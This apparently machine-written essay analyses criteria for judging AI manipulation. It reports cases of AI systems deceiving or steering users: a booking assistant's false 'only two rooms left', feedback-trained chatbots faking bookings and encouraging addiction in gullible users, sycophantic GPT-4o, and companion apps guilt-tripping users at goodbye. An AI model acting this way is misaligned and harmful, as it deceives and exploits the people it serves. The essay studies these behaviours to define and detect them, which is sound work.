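# When effect, incentive and intent criteria disagree about AI manipulation

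## Three criteria for manipulation and the questions they ask

AI systems such as chatbots, sales agents and recommender systems (programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees) can influence what a person believes, feels or decides. People object to this influence when it is manipulative, even where they would welcome honest advice on the same subject. Researchers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some look at its effect on the person, some at what the system's training or its owner's business rewards, and some at the system's aim.

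In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues found that notions of manipulation vary along four axes: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. Their own definition leaves out harm. They consider a system manipulative if it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", and does so intentionally and covertly.

Incentives, intent and harm can each also be used alone as a test for manipulation. Under the *effect criterion*, influence is manipulative if it leaves the person's beliefs, decisions or welfare worse than a stated baseline. Under the *incentive criterion*, it is manipulative, or at least suspect, if the system's training or its deployer's business rewards changing people in that way. Under the *intent criterion*, it is manipulative only if the system acts in order to bring about the change, through a plan or something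 that functions as one.

### A case that satisfies all three

For example, a hotel-booking assistant might be trained with rewards for completed sales, while its operator earns a commission on each one. A buyer is looking at a room for €180 and plans to compare prices that evening. Before replying, the assistant works out a plan to make her feel hurried so that she books before looking elsewhere. It then tells her that there are "only two rooms left", although the hotel has forty free. She books at once, so she never sees the same room for €140 on the hotel's own site.

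The case meets the effect criterion because she has a false belief about the hotel and has paid €40 too much. It also meets the incentive criterion because hurrying buyers raises both the commission and the training reward. The plan determines whether it meets the intent criterion.

These verdicts depend on different facts. The effect criterion uses a fact about the buyer, the €40, which an investigator could establish without knowing how the assistant works. The incentive criterion uses the commission in the contract and the training reward in the developer's records, both of which existed before this buyer arrived. The intent criterion uses the plan in the assistant's workings, which would have been there even if she had ignored the message. An investigator with access to only one of these sources could confidently apply only one of the criteria.

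### What training and business reward

Under Carroll and colleagues' informal definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. Reward is the score that training is designed to increase, such as the number of sales or the approval of human raters. The definition covers any behaviour that raises this score, including giving clear answers and offering good prices.

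For manipulation, the narrower question is whether the reward depends on changing the person. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this question precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes represent a system's decisions and rewards. The diagram for the booking assistant needs only three nodes: the assistant's message, the buyer's state (what she believes and how hurried she feels) and the reward. Arrows run from the message to her state and from her state to the reward.

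The assistant has what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* on the buyer's state if its influence on that state, taken by itself, makes a difference to the reward. Suppose that, of a hundred buyers, fifty will book whatever the assistant says, thirty will book only if they feel hurried, and twenty will leave in any case. The false line brings eighty bookings and an honest line fifty. If the assistant still used the false line, but every buyer had the state of mind that the honest line would have produced, bookings would drop to fifty. The thirty extra bookings therefore depend on the assistant's influence on the buyers' state, so the incentive exists. Strictly, the difference has to appear under every policy that earns the maximum reward. A *policy* is the system's general way of responding across all users, as opposed to one conversation.

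Everitt and colleagues also proved that an incentive can be tested for using the diagram alone, without numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the person's state if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that state to the reward. "Admits" means only that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive. If hurried buyers booked no more often than calm ones, the assistant would have no incentive to hurry anybody, even though the diagram could still contain the path.

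The shortcut is still useful to a designer, because removing the path removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender rewarded for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by shifting those opinions. They suggest that it might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user is easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. This works only if the predictions reflect the original preferences without the influence of earlier posts.

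A path from message to person to reward is not enough to meet the incentive criterion, because such paths are extremely common. A maths tutor that earns reward when its pupils pass a test has the same three-node diagram as the booking assistant, with "knowledge" in the middle. The criterion therefore needs the phrase "in that way", which requires the reward to come from hurrying people, frightening them or keeping them ignorant, and not merely from changing them. The diagrams also do not measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

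The other caution is that a system may not act on an incentive, as Carroll and colleagues themselves point out. Training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded most, or other behaviour may be rewarded equally. Training may also give the system an aim that differs from the reward. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end, even though the reward in training had been for collecting the coin.

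A business incentive is tied even more loosely to the assistant's behavior. The operator's commission affects the assistant only through people, who choose the training reward, write the instructions and decide which version to keep. A company might profit from hurried buyers while its assistant's training rewards only accurate answers. Whether the assistant then meets the incentive criterion depends on whether we count the company's incentive or the assistant's.

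### What the system is aiming at

An incentive is a feature of the set-up around an AI system, whereas an intention, if the system can have one, is a feature of the system itself. Three groups of researchers have tried to define intention without assuming a human mind.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguishes intending an action from intending to affect an outcome. An agent intends an action if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to do better. By that standard, a well-trained assistant intends nearly every sentence it produces, so intending an action is almost useless as a test for manipulation.

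Intending to affect an outcome is harder to define. The test is to imagine that the outcome will take the value the action would have given it, whatever the agent does. If some other action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intended to affect that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who wants an inheritance that his cousin Rufus blocks, and who bombs the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would stay at home if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant the bomb if Sibella were. He therefore intends to affect Rufus's fate but not Sibella's.

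*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work and corrects a flaw in it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it means to intend a particular outcome, but their definition allows an agent to intend things it cannot influence. A recommender rewarded for watch time would count as intending that a viewer fall asleep with the app running, merely because that is the best possible outcome for it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can cause.

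Their formal condition compares the reward that the system expects from its actual policy with the reward it would expect from some alternative policy if the outcome in question were guaranteed to be the same as under the actual policy. If the second reward is at least as large as the first, the system chose its policy to secure that outcome. The guarantee must also cover only the outcomes and circumstances needed for the comparison.

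Of the hundred buyers, eighty book if the assistant uses the false line and fifty if it uses the honest one. If the thirty waverers were guaranteed to book, the honest line would also bring in eighty bookings. If only twenty-nine were, it would still fall short. So the assistant intentionally causes those thirty bookings, but not the fifty that would have come in anyway. It also intends the waverers' false belief about the rooms as a means to those bookings, since anyone who had that belief would book. The buyers' €40 loss from overpaying is a side effect, because if they were €40 poorer and nothing else changed, the honest line would still bring in only fifty bookings.

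The assistant might still count as having intent under a legal definition. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws its definitions from criminal law. On Ashton's account, an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The result need not be likely or wanted for its own sake. English law also recognises *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the actor knows to be virtually certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but courts can still treat him as intending their deaths. Similarly, if the booking assistant predicts that hurried buyers will almost certainly overpay, it obliquely intends the overpayment. Ward and colleagues deliberately define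 only direct intent. Recklessness, the conscious taking of an unreasonable risk, is a lower level of fault than either kind of intent. Ashton thinks courts may use it if they decide that algorithms are incapable of intent.

All this leaves open what the system has to be aiming at before its influence becomes manipulative. There are at least three candidates:

- An aim to influence. Teachers and doctors have it, and so does anyone who gives advice and hopes that somebody will take it.
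- An aim to influence by means indifferent to good reasons. The system picks whatever will move the person, and whether the words give her a good reason to move plays no part in the choice.
- An aim to mislead or harm. The system is after the false belief or the loss, for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

Verdicts depend on which kind of intent the criterion requires. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user either the genre she likes or something addictive. Both policies earn full watch time, and under both the system intentionally causes her to watch. A bare aim to influence is present in both cases, so treating it as sufficient produces a *false alarm*, which is acceptable influence flagged as manipulation. Requiring an aim to harm would *miss* the booking assistant, letting wrongful manipulation through, because the assistant has no such aim. Indifference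 to good reasons fits the booking case best, since the assistant would have told the truth about the rooms if the truth had sold more of them.

Ward and colleagues propose testing whether a system intends an outcome by telling it that the outcome has already happened and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Instructed to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. This looks like an intention that came from the instruction, not from any reward in training for getting users to say "banana".

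In another trial by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. We cannot tell from the behaviour alone why it changed course. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognised the text as a recipe for C-4 until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have known, and the new wording changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

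The intent criterion comes in weaker and stronger versions. Carroll and colleagues require only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Ward and colleagues object that it is unclear what acting "as if" pursuing an incentive means, so they offer a test. The strongest version demands a *represented aim*, a goal that the system encodes internally and that guides its choice of output, as opposed to a habit left by training. Ashton points out that experts can, in principle, inspect the inside of an algorithm, whereas courts cannot inspect a defendant's mind. He also notes that some learning algorithms make no explicit prediction of what their actions will lead to, so an expert who inspected one might find nothing that shows intent.

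### What happens to the person

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, avoids the problem by defining deception and manipulation without reference to the system's mental states. He argues that a chatbot that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. His definitions compare a statement's effect on a person with what she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, in which she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think it over. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices.

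If someone gives a proposition a probability of 30 per cent but would give it 60 with full information and time, a statement that moves her to 20 or to 95 is deceptive, because either leaves her further from 60 than she started. For choices, Tarsney uses a plainer comparison with what she would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened. The influence is manipulative if, from the semi-ideal standpoint, she would regard the new choice as worse. The booking message fails both tests.

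The conditions are only "semi" ideal because Tarsney wants an experimenter to be able to create them, or something close. The person must have had the documents and the time, but nobody has to assume that she reasons well. A fully ideal standard would require someone to decide what is rational or good for her, and he thinks this would license AI systems to deceive people for their own good. His examples are a system that conceals evidence of vaccine side effects so that people believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe, and one that exaggerates the short-term benefits of exercise. He concedes that testing even one model directly in this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

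Another version of the effect criterion is based on harm. Carroll and colleagues quote a counterfactual account from work by Richens and others, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This account depends on what actually happened to her, while Tarsney's definitions depend on what a statement *tends* to do. If a buyer isn't swayed by the false line, it does her no counterfactual harm, but it may still be manipulative on Tarsney's definition.

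Neither version gives a verdict until somebody has named what to measure. In the booking case four measures happen to agree:

| What one measures | The person is worse off if | The booking buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | she ends up with a false belief | thinks that two rooms remain, when forty do |
| Evidence | she has less to go on, or a more lopsided selection | stopped before comparing prices |
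| Choice | she does what she would not endorse with information and time | booked at €180 |
| Welfare | she fares worse | is €40 poorer |

Different measures of an AI's effect on people can disagree. In Tarsney's vaccine case, people end up with a true belief but doctored evidence. In his exercise case, they end up with a false belief but better health, so the exercise coach will pass if the evaluator measures welfare but not if they measure truth.

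Some studies measure less than any of the four requires. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and detects its effects using belief shift, the change in what people believe over a conversation. Belief shift is easy to record, and earlier work had found it in everyday advice conversations with agents that pursued hidden incentives. But a lesson also shifts beliefs, so a shift counts as evidence under the effect criterion only if beliefs change for the worse.

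The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. Compared with an honest message, the booking assistant cost the buyer €40. But suppose that without any assistant she would have rung a travel agent and paid €200. Against that baseline the assistant saved her €20 despite its false statement, and a welfare version of the effect criterion would find no manipulation. Each comparison is legitimate for some purpose, since the first isolates the effect of the message and the second evaluates the product. A company defending itself will naturally prefer the second. Carroll and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as one of the difficulties in defining harm from AI systems. A formula probably can't settle that choice, because it depends on what the person was entitled to expect.

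The intent criterion also has a baseline, because what an agent intends can depend on which alternatives its choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

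### Covertness and tactics

Definitions of manipulation often include two other features, neither of which matches any one of the three criteria. The first is *covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is influencing her. Carroll and colleagues make it one of their four axes, and the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence.

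Requiring manipulation to be covert is probably too strict. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* raises the objection that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. Tarsney agrees, and points to advertising and political messages, whose audiences know that someone is trying to influence them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a proxy for manipulation that is good on average but sometimes backfires. Covertness is also hard to score, as the booking buyer's case shows. She can read the message and may know about the commission, but she cannot see the state of the hotel's bookings. A banner reading "this assistant may use urgency to encourage sales" would make the influence less covert, but many people would still hurry to book.

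A *manipulative tactic* is a recognisable means of influence, such as guilt or false urgency, and it counts whether or not it works. "Only two rooms left" is false urgency, familiar from websites designed to push visitors into purchases. Reviewers can spot a tactic from the transcript alone, which is useful when they have to check millions of conversations. But a transcript does not show whether the buyer believed the line, whether the system had a plan, or what the training rewarded. The same words could come from a system that calculated their effect or from one that had merely copied them from travel sites, and philosophers disagree about whether influence without intent can be manipulation.

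If each of the three criteria is either met or not met, there are eight possible combinations. The booking assistant meets all three. An assistant that earns a flat fee and truthfully reports forty free rooms, with no plan to hurry anyone and no loss to the buyer, meets none. The criteria disagree in the other six combinations, three of which meet one criterion and three of which meet two.

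## An assistant trained for engagement with no aim of its own

A companion chatbot is an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. Suppose a developer trains one with rewards for *engagement*, which means measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. A user writes that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies, "Already? I'll be so lonely without you." She feels bad and stays for another twenty minutes, though she had meant to go to sleep.

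The case meets the incentive criterion, because the reply earned reward by making her feel guilty. It often meets the effect criterion too. She did something she would not endorse after thinking it over, which meets the choice measure, and she lost sleep, which meets the welfare measure. Intent appears to be missing if the criterion requires a plan or a represented aim, because the system need not represent her staying as a goal. The chatbot could still meet a looser "as if" version of the intent criterion, because it behaves just as it would if it were trying to keep her.

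### How guilt can spread without a plan

Suppose that when users say goodbye, 10 in 100 keep talking after a plain farewell from the chatbot, and 14 in 100 do after a guilt-laden one. The chatbot starts out using guilt in 5 of every 100 farewells because the text it learned from contained some. Each round of training makes a kind of reply more or less common in proportion to the share of users it keeps, so the odds of a guilt-laden farewell grow by a factor of 14/10, or 1.4, every round. Guilt appears in about 60 of 100 farewells after ten rounds, and in about 98 after twenty.

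This calculation uses only how common each kind of reply is and how many users stayed after it, and doesn't take loneliness or bedtime into account. A developer could run the same process with two stock sentences and a spreadsheet, and nobody would attribute a desire for company to the spreadsheet.

The four extra users give the system an instrumental control incentive on users' feelings. But a funny story that kept fourteen people would have earned the same reward. Training reinforces whichever replies keep the most users, so the system learns to use guilt only if no other reply it happens to try keeps more.

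A real language model, with billions of weights adjusted in training, is more complicated than a spreadsheet. One that learned to predict users' reactions and choose its replies accordingly would also keep fourteen. It would earn the same reward as a model that had only learned a habit, so nobody can tell from the training objective or a log of ordinary farewells which one the developer has built.

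### Training on approval from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded based on users' reactions. They rewarded approval rather than time spent, but both rewards have the same weakness because they depend on how the user responds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

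There were four tasks. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling or theft and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the failure. In the third, users wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and were in a better mood afterwards if they tried it. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

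Harmful behaviour appeared in all four tasks within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged addictions, the booking assistant falsely claimed to have made bookings, the adviser left out the risks, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. Harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They claim that such behaviour can emerge, not that it is common.

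Most people would not give a thumbs-up to a therapist who recommended theft, so the researchers also tested the therapy chatbot on a mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their profiles described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

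One comparison gave the model the same user with two different profiles. Pedro, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days, is exhausted and asks whether a small hit would get him through the week. When his profile describes him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model tells him to take the hit. When it describes him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, the model suggests exercise and meditation.

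The model could also learn to target gameable users by cues other than gullibility. In one variant, the gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the gullible profiles. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

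Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little, even when it made up to three quarters of the data. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This reduced some of the harm, but none of the four versions clearly beat the others. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble detecting this as harmful. Standard tests were also poor at detecting the harm. Scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely moved, and extra safety training improved them without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

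### Whether habit can explain the targeting

Singling out vulnerable users looks strategic, and when Williams and colleagues gave the trained therapy model a private scratchpad, its reasoning sometimes looked strategic too. About Pedro, it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." In another example, which the researchers describe as rare, it wrote that its motive was to keep control over the user's life.

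There are good reasons to discount these passages. The model was told to state its goals, explain why it had them, and continue until it reached "the root" of its motivation. A model given those instructions will state a motive whether or not one is driving its behavior. The model had not been trained with the scratchpad, and earlier research had found that such reasoning can fail to reflect how a model reaches its answer. In most cases the model defended its harmful advice as good for the user, which is no more credible than its talk of control. Williams and colleagues call such justifications "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) and draw no firm conclusion about intent.

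The targeting could be a habit, because habits can be conditional. Training can reinforce the rule "encourage people who like red" without any reasoning by the model about why following it earns reward. But a model that plans would use the same cue, so the colour result doesn't rule out a plan.

The booking assistant that lied and the one that discouraged users came from separate training runs. Once the filter blocked the lie, training produced discouragement, which also won approval. So although the shift looks like a schemer changing tactics under supervision, neither finished model need have changed its behavior.

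So the evidence is consistent with the assistant having no aim, but doesn't establish it. The assumption is also less safe for newer systems. A small model from 2024 may have had little ability to predict how a particular person would react. A more capable model can do so more easily, which would also make planning easier.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the update partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. The company believes these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger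 and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

The tests before launch had mostly looked good. A small group of users liked the update, though some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. The company chose to launch because of the users' reaction and later described this as "the wrong call". The model was therefore selected for approval twice, first in training and then when managers decided to ship it.

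OpenAI writes that the model "aimed to please the user", but its account contains no evidence about whether the system represented that aim. The account describes a reward and the behaviour that followed, and the link between them is an early assessment because several changes were made together. It also doesn't include a count of the people the update left worse off. The episode is strong evidence for the incentive criterion, though the reward was for approval and not time spent. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback, which improves the incentive but doesn't remove it.

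*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users treat sycophancy as a by-product of training, while many see it as a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. Both explanations partly fit the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI did not intend to build a sycophantic model but chose to release one that its own testers had doubts about.

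### Companion apps and the goodbye

The nearest real counterpart to the bedtime case comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent, and it was more than half in the longest conversations.

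They then audited six popular companion apps by collecting each app's replies to 200 goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic, which is the widely quoted 37 per cent. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so the share for all six is 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

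De Freitas and colleagues point to the business model, since the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and offered no premium add-ons when they studied it. However, one contrasting app is weak evidence, and the incentive doesn't predict the rates among the other apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but their rates were 59, 57 and 13.5 per cent respectively.

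The audit also does not show where the lines came from. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning produced them, and a companion could be imitating clingy characters in its training text. If a developer had written "do not let the user leave" into the instructions, that developer would have had the aim. The audit therefore shows that the behaviour in the bedtime case exists, but not that it arose without intent.

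Experiments measured the effects of these tactics. In one, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five lines from the audit. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
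|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 conversations where the person wrote back, they repeated that they were leaving, and many people were just being polite. These results support a finding of manipulation on the choice measure. The loss on the welfare measure is small, at most about 80 extra seconds on average, and De Freitas and colleagues did not study lasting harm.

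The researchers asked participants how guilty, angry, curious and amused they had felt, and only curiosity and anger helped to explain why they stayed. The pleading line worked a little, but apparently not through guilt, the feeling it seems written to produce. The researchers suggest that this may be because the acquaintance was so short. Training a system on engagement reinforces the line regardless of why it works.

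The business incentive also depends on what a company rewards. Judging by the table, a company that rewards minutes of conversation would keep the pleading line, while one that rewards customer loyalty might drop it because it makes people want to quit. Both would keep the teasing line, which held people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit. As with the filter in the booking task, a more careful reward may select for tactics that people mind less or fail to notice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the work, adds that curiosity has less effect when people perceive an intention to manipulate, so users are evidently on guard against intent, which a chatbot working from habit doesn't have.

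Two papers from 2026 suggest what can happen in longer relationships with chatbots. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker attribute this behaviour to profit-driven design. The interviews and chat histories can document what the companions wrote, but not how developers trained them. The researchers found some participants through public posts about such relationships, so the sample cannot show how common the behaviour is. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that dependence is a predictable result when people with unmet needs for care use systems built to keep them engaged, and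 that the chatbot can gradually displace therapy and friends. Losing therapy or friends would count for far more under the effect criterion than a minute's delay at bedtime.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Many philosophers would say that a chatbot with no aim cannot manipulate anybody. Robert Noggle's influential 1996 account treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator accepts for them. On this account, intent separates manipulation from other things that influence people without giving them reasons, such as the weather. But a user who stays up out of guilt loses the same sleep whether the line that made them feel guilty came from a plan or a habit. A developer could also escape the charge by deliberately not finding out why its chatbot's replies work.

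Marcia Baron's *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014) defends a weaker intent requirement, on which a manipulator need not think of himself as manipulating. He may simply aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne's *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014) goes further, arguing that people can manipulate without intending to. Manne imagines Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts that make them feel guilty, without consciously intending that effect. Neither example quite fits the chatbot, because Baron's reckless manipulator still has an aim, and Joan plausibly wants her relatives' attention, even if she would deny that the gifts are for that. The two papers give good grounds for dropping the requirement of *conscious* intention, but it is a further step to say that a system with no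 aim can manipulate.

Jessica Pepp and co-authors, in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), and Sven Nyholm allow that machines can manipulate in a looser sense than people do. Ordinary language already allows similar uses. A chess program can threaten a queen without malice, and its opponent still needs to recognise the threat. Likewise, a word for what the chatbot does to people is useful to those who have to protect them from it. But it is unclear how much of the word's usual meaning the looser sense keeps. "Manipulation" normally implies that somebody has wronged somebody. If the machine is not to blame, either its makers are responsible for the wrong or the word now only labels a kind of effect. A looser sense also needs some criterion other than intent to exclude things like rain, which changes what people do without manipulating them.

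In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reasons for it. This describes the bedtime case well. The guilt-laden line became common because users stayed, and it would have become just as common even if they had all needed to get up early. Klenk's account also distinguishes a good tutor, whose method depends on giving pupils reasons.

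One objection is that indifference is too common to be a mark of manipulation. A catchy tune on a shop's loudspeakers gives nobody a reason to buy, but most people would not call it manipulation. The more serious objection here is that Klenk's influencer still aims at a result, and a chatbot with no aim cannot, strictly, be indifferent about means. The aim must belong to someone else, most naturally the developer, who chose engagement as the goal and let training find the means. On that reading, the bedtime case is manipulation by the developer through the chatbot. This seems the best of the four answers for a system that really works from habit, because it accounts for both the user's complaint and the missing plan. However, it brings the verdict close to that of the incentive criterion, and it is less convincing if the developer had no idea that the chatbot could use guilt.

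### A test that separates habit from aim

Someone who acts to bring about a result will usually change methods when the old one stops working, whereas someone acting out of habit tends to carry on. An experimenter can therefore change what the tactic achieves and see whether the system adapts.

Suppose the finished chatbot uses guilt in 90 of 100 farewells. The experimenter stops all training, so that any adaptation must come from the system itself. She then adds to the user's profile that this person closes the app at once if made to feel guilty but lingers if wished a good night. A system that aims to keep the user talking should switch to "good night", while a system that uses guilt out of habit should go on using it in about 90 of 100 farewells. Ward and colleagues' version, in which the experimenter tells the system that the outcome has already happened, works the same way. If the app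 will stay open for twenty minutes whatever the chatbot writes, a chatbot that aims to keep it open has no reason to use guilt.

The experiment needs several controls. The chatbot may not have understood the profile, so the experimenter should ask it separately which reply would keep this user longer. Any added sentence might change the chatbot's replies, so she should also try an irrelevant one of the same length. A chatbot with ordinary safety training may stop using guilt merely because the profile says that the user dislikes it, so the profile could instead say that the user stays only if somebody recites a bus timetable, which an aim to keep the user would explain better than politeness would. Other profiles could describe what makes the user leave sooner, because a system that merely acts on hints would follow those too.

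Williams and colleagues ran a trial that comes close to this. They told their therapy model that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, while his profile still described him as dependent on the chatbot. The model recommended the drug anyway in 19 of 20 attempts. This is strong evidence against the model having the concern for the user that it often expressed in its reasoning. It is little evidence on whether the model was seeking approval, because the warning changed what the advice would do to the user and not how he would rate it. A better test for that aim would take the model that had learned to encourage people who like red and present it with a user who likes red but gives a thumbs-down to anyone who encourages him. The model would still encourage him if it were following a habit tied to the colour, but not if it were seeking approval.

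If the chatbot passed the controls and adapted across many unfamiliar situations, that would be good evidence that its choice of words depends on their predicted effect. This would satisfy a functional version of the intent criterion, so the bedtime case would involve intent in that sense. It would not show that the system encodes the goal internally, since a large enough collection of learned responses could produce the same behaviour. To establish that, researchers would have to find the goal inside the model and show that altering it changes the replies. Even then, an aim to keep the user talking would not amount to an aim to harm her.

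If the chatbot interpreted the profile correctly and still used guilt, habit would be the better explanation, at least for the goal that the experimenter tested. The system might still be pursuing another goal, such as playing a needy character convincingly. Finding habit would not change the incentive and effect verdicts, because users would still be staying up and the reward would still favour the line that kept them talking. But a company that saw this result and kept the same reward could no longer claim not to know how its product retains users.

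## A deliberate, harmless nudge toward a true belief

In the bedtime case there was a reward for changing the user, but perhaps no aim to do so. An assistant can also have the aim without the reward. Suppose a public library runs a free reference assistant, and a reader curious about the history of surgery asks it whether a certain operation was safer than the one it replaced. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it was. It was safer, and the assistant plans its reply so that she will come to believe this. She is not facing surgery or advising anyone who is, so nothing she does will depend on the answer. The library earns nothing if she changes her mind, and the assistant's training did not reward it for changing minds.

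An aim like this can come from an instruction, as it seems to have done when GPT-4 hinted at a banana. The case then involves an intent to influence but no incentive. It also doesn't meet the effect criterion, whether measured by truth or by welfare, because the reader ends up with a true belief and loses nothing. If this is manipulation, it must be because of how the assistant changes the reader's mind.

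### Four ways to change the same belief

Suppose that in one trial 10 of every 100 patients died after the new operation and 13 of every 100 after the old one, while a smaller trial slightly favoured the old one. Together the trials support the claim at about 60 per cent. The assistant could use any of four means:

- Sound evidence. It describes both trials and explains how small they were.
- One-sided evidence. It describes the favourable trial accurately and leaves out the other.
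- Framing. It describes both trials, but writes of the larger one that 90 per cent of patients *survived* the new operation while 13 per cent *died* after the old one.
- A bad argument. It writes that surgeons never adopt a new operation unless it is safer, when in fact they may adopt one because it is quicker or cheaper.

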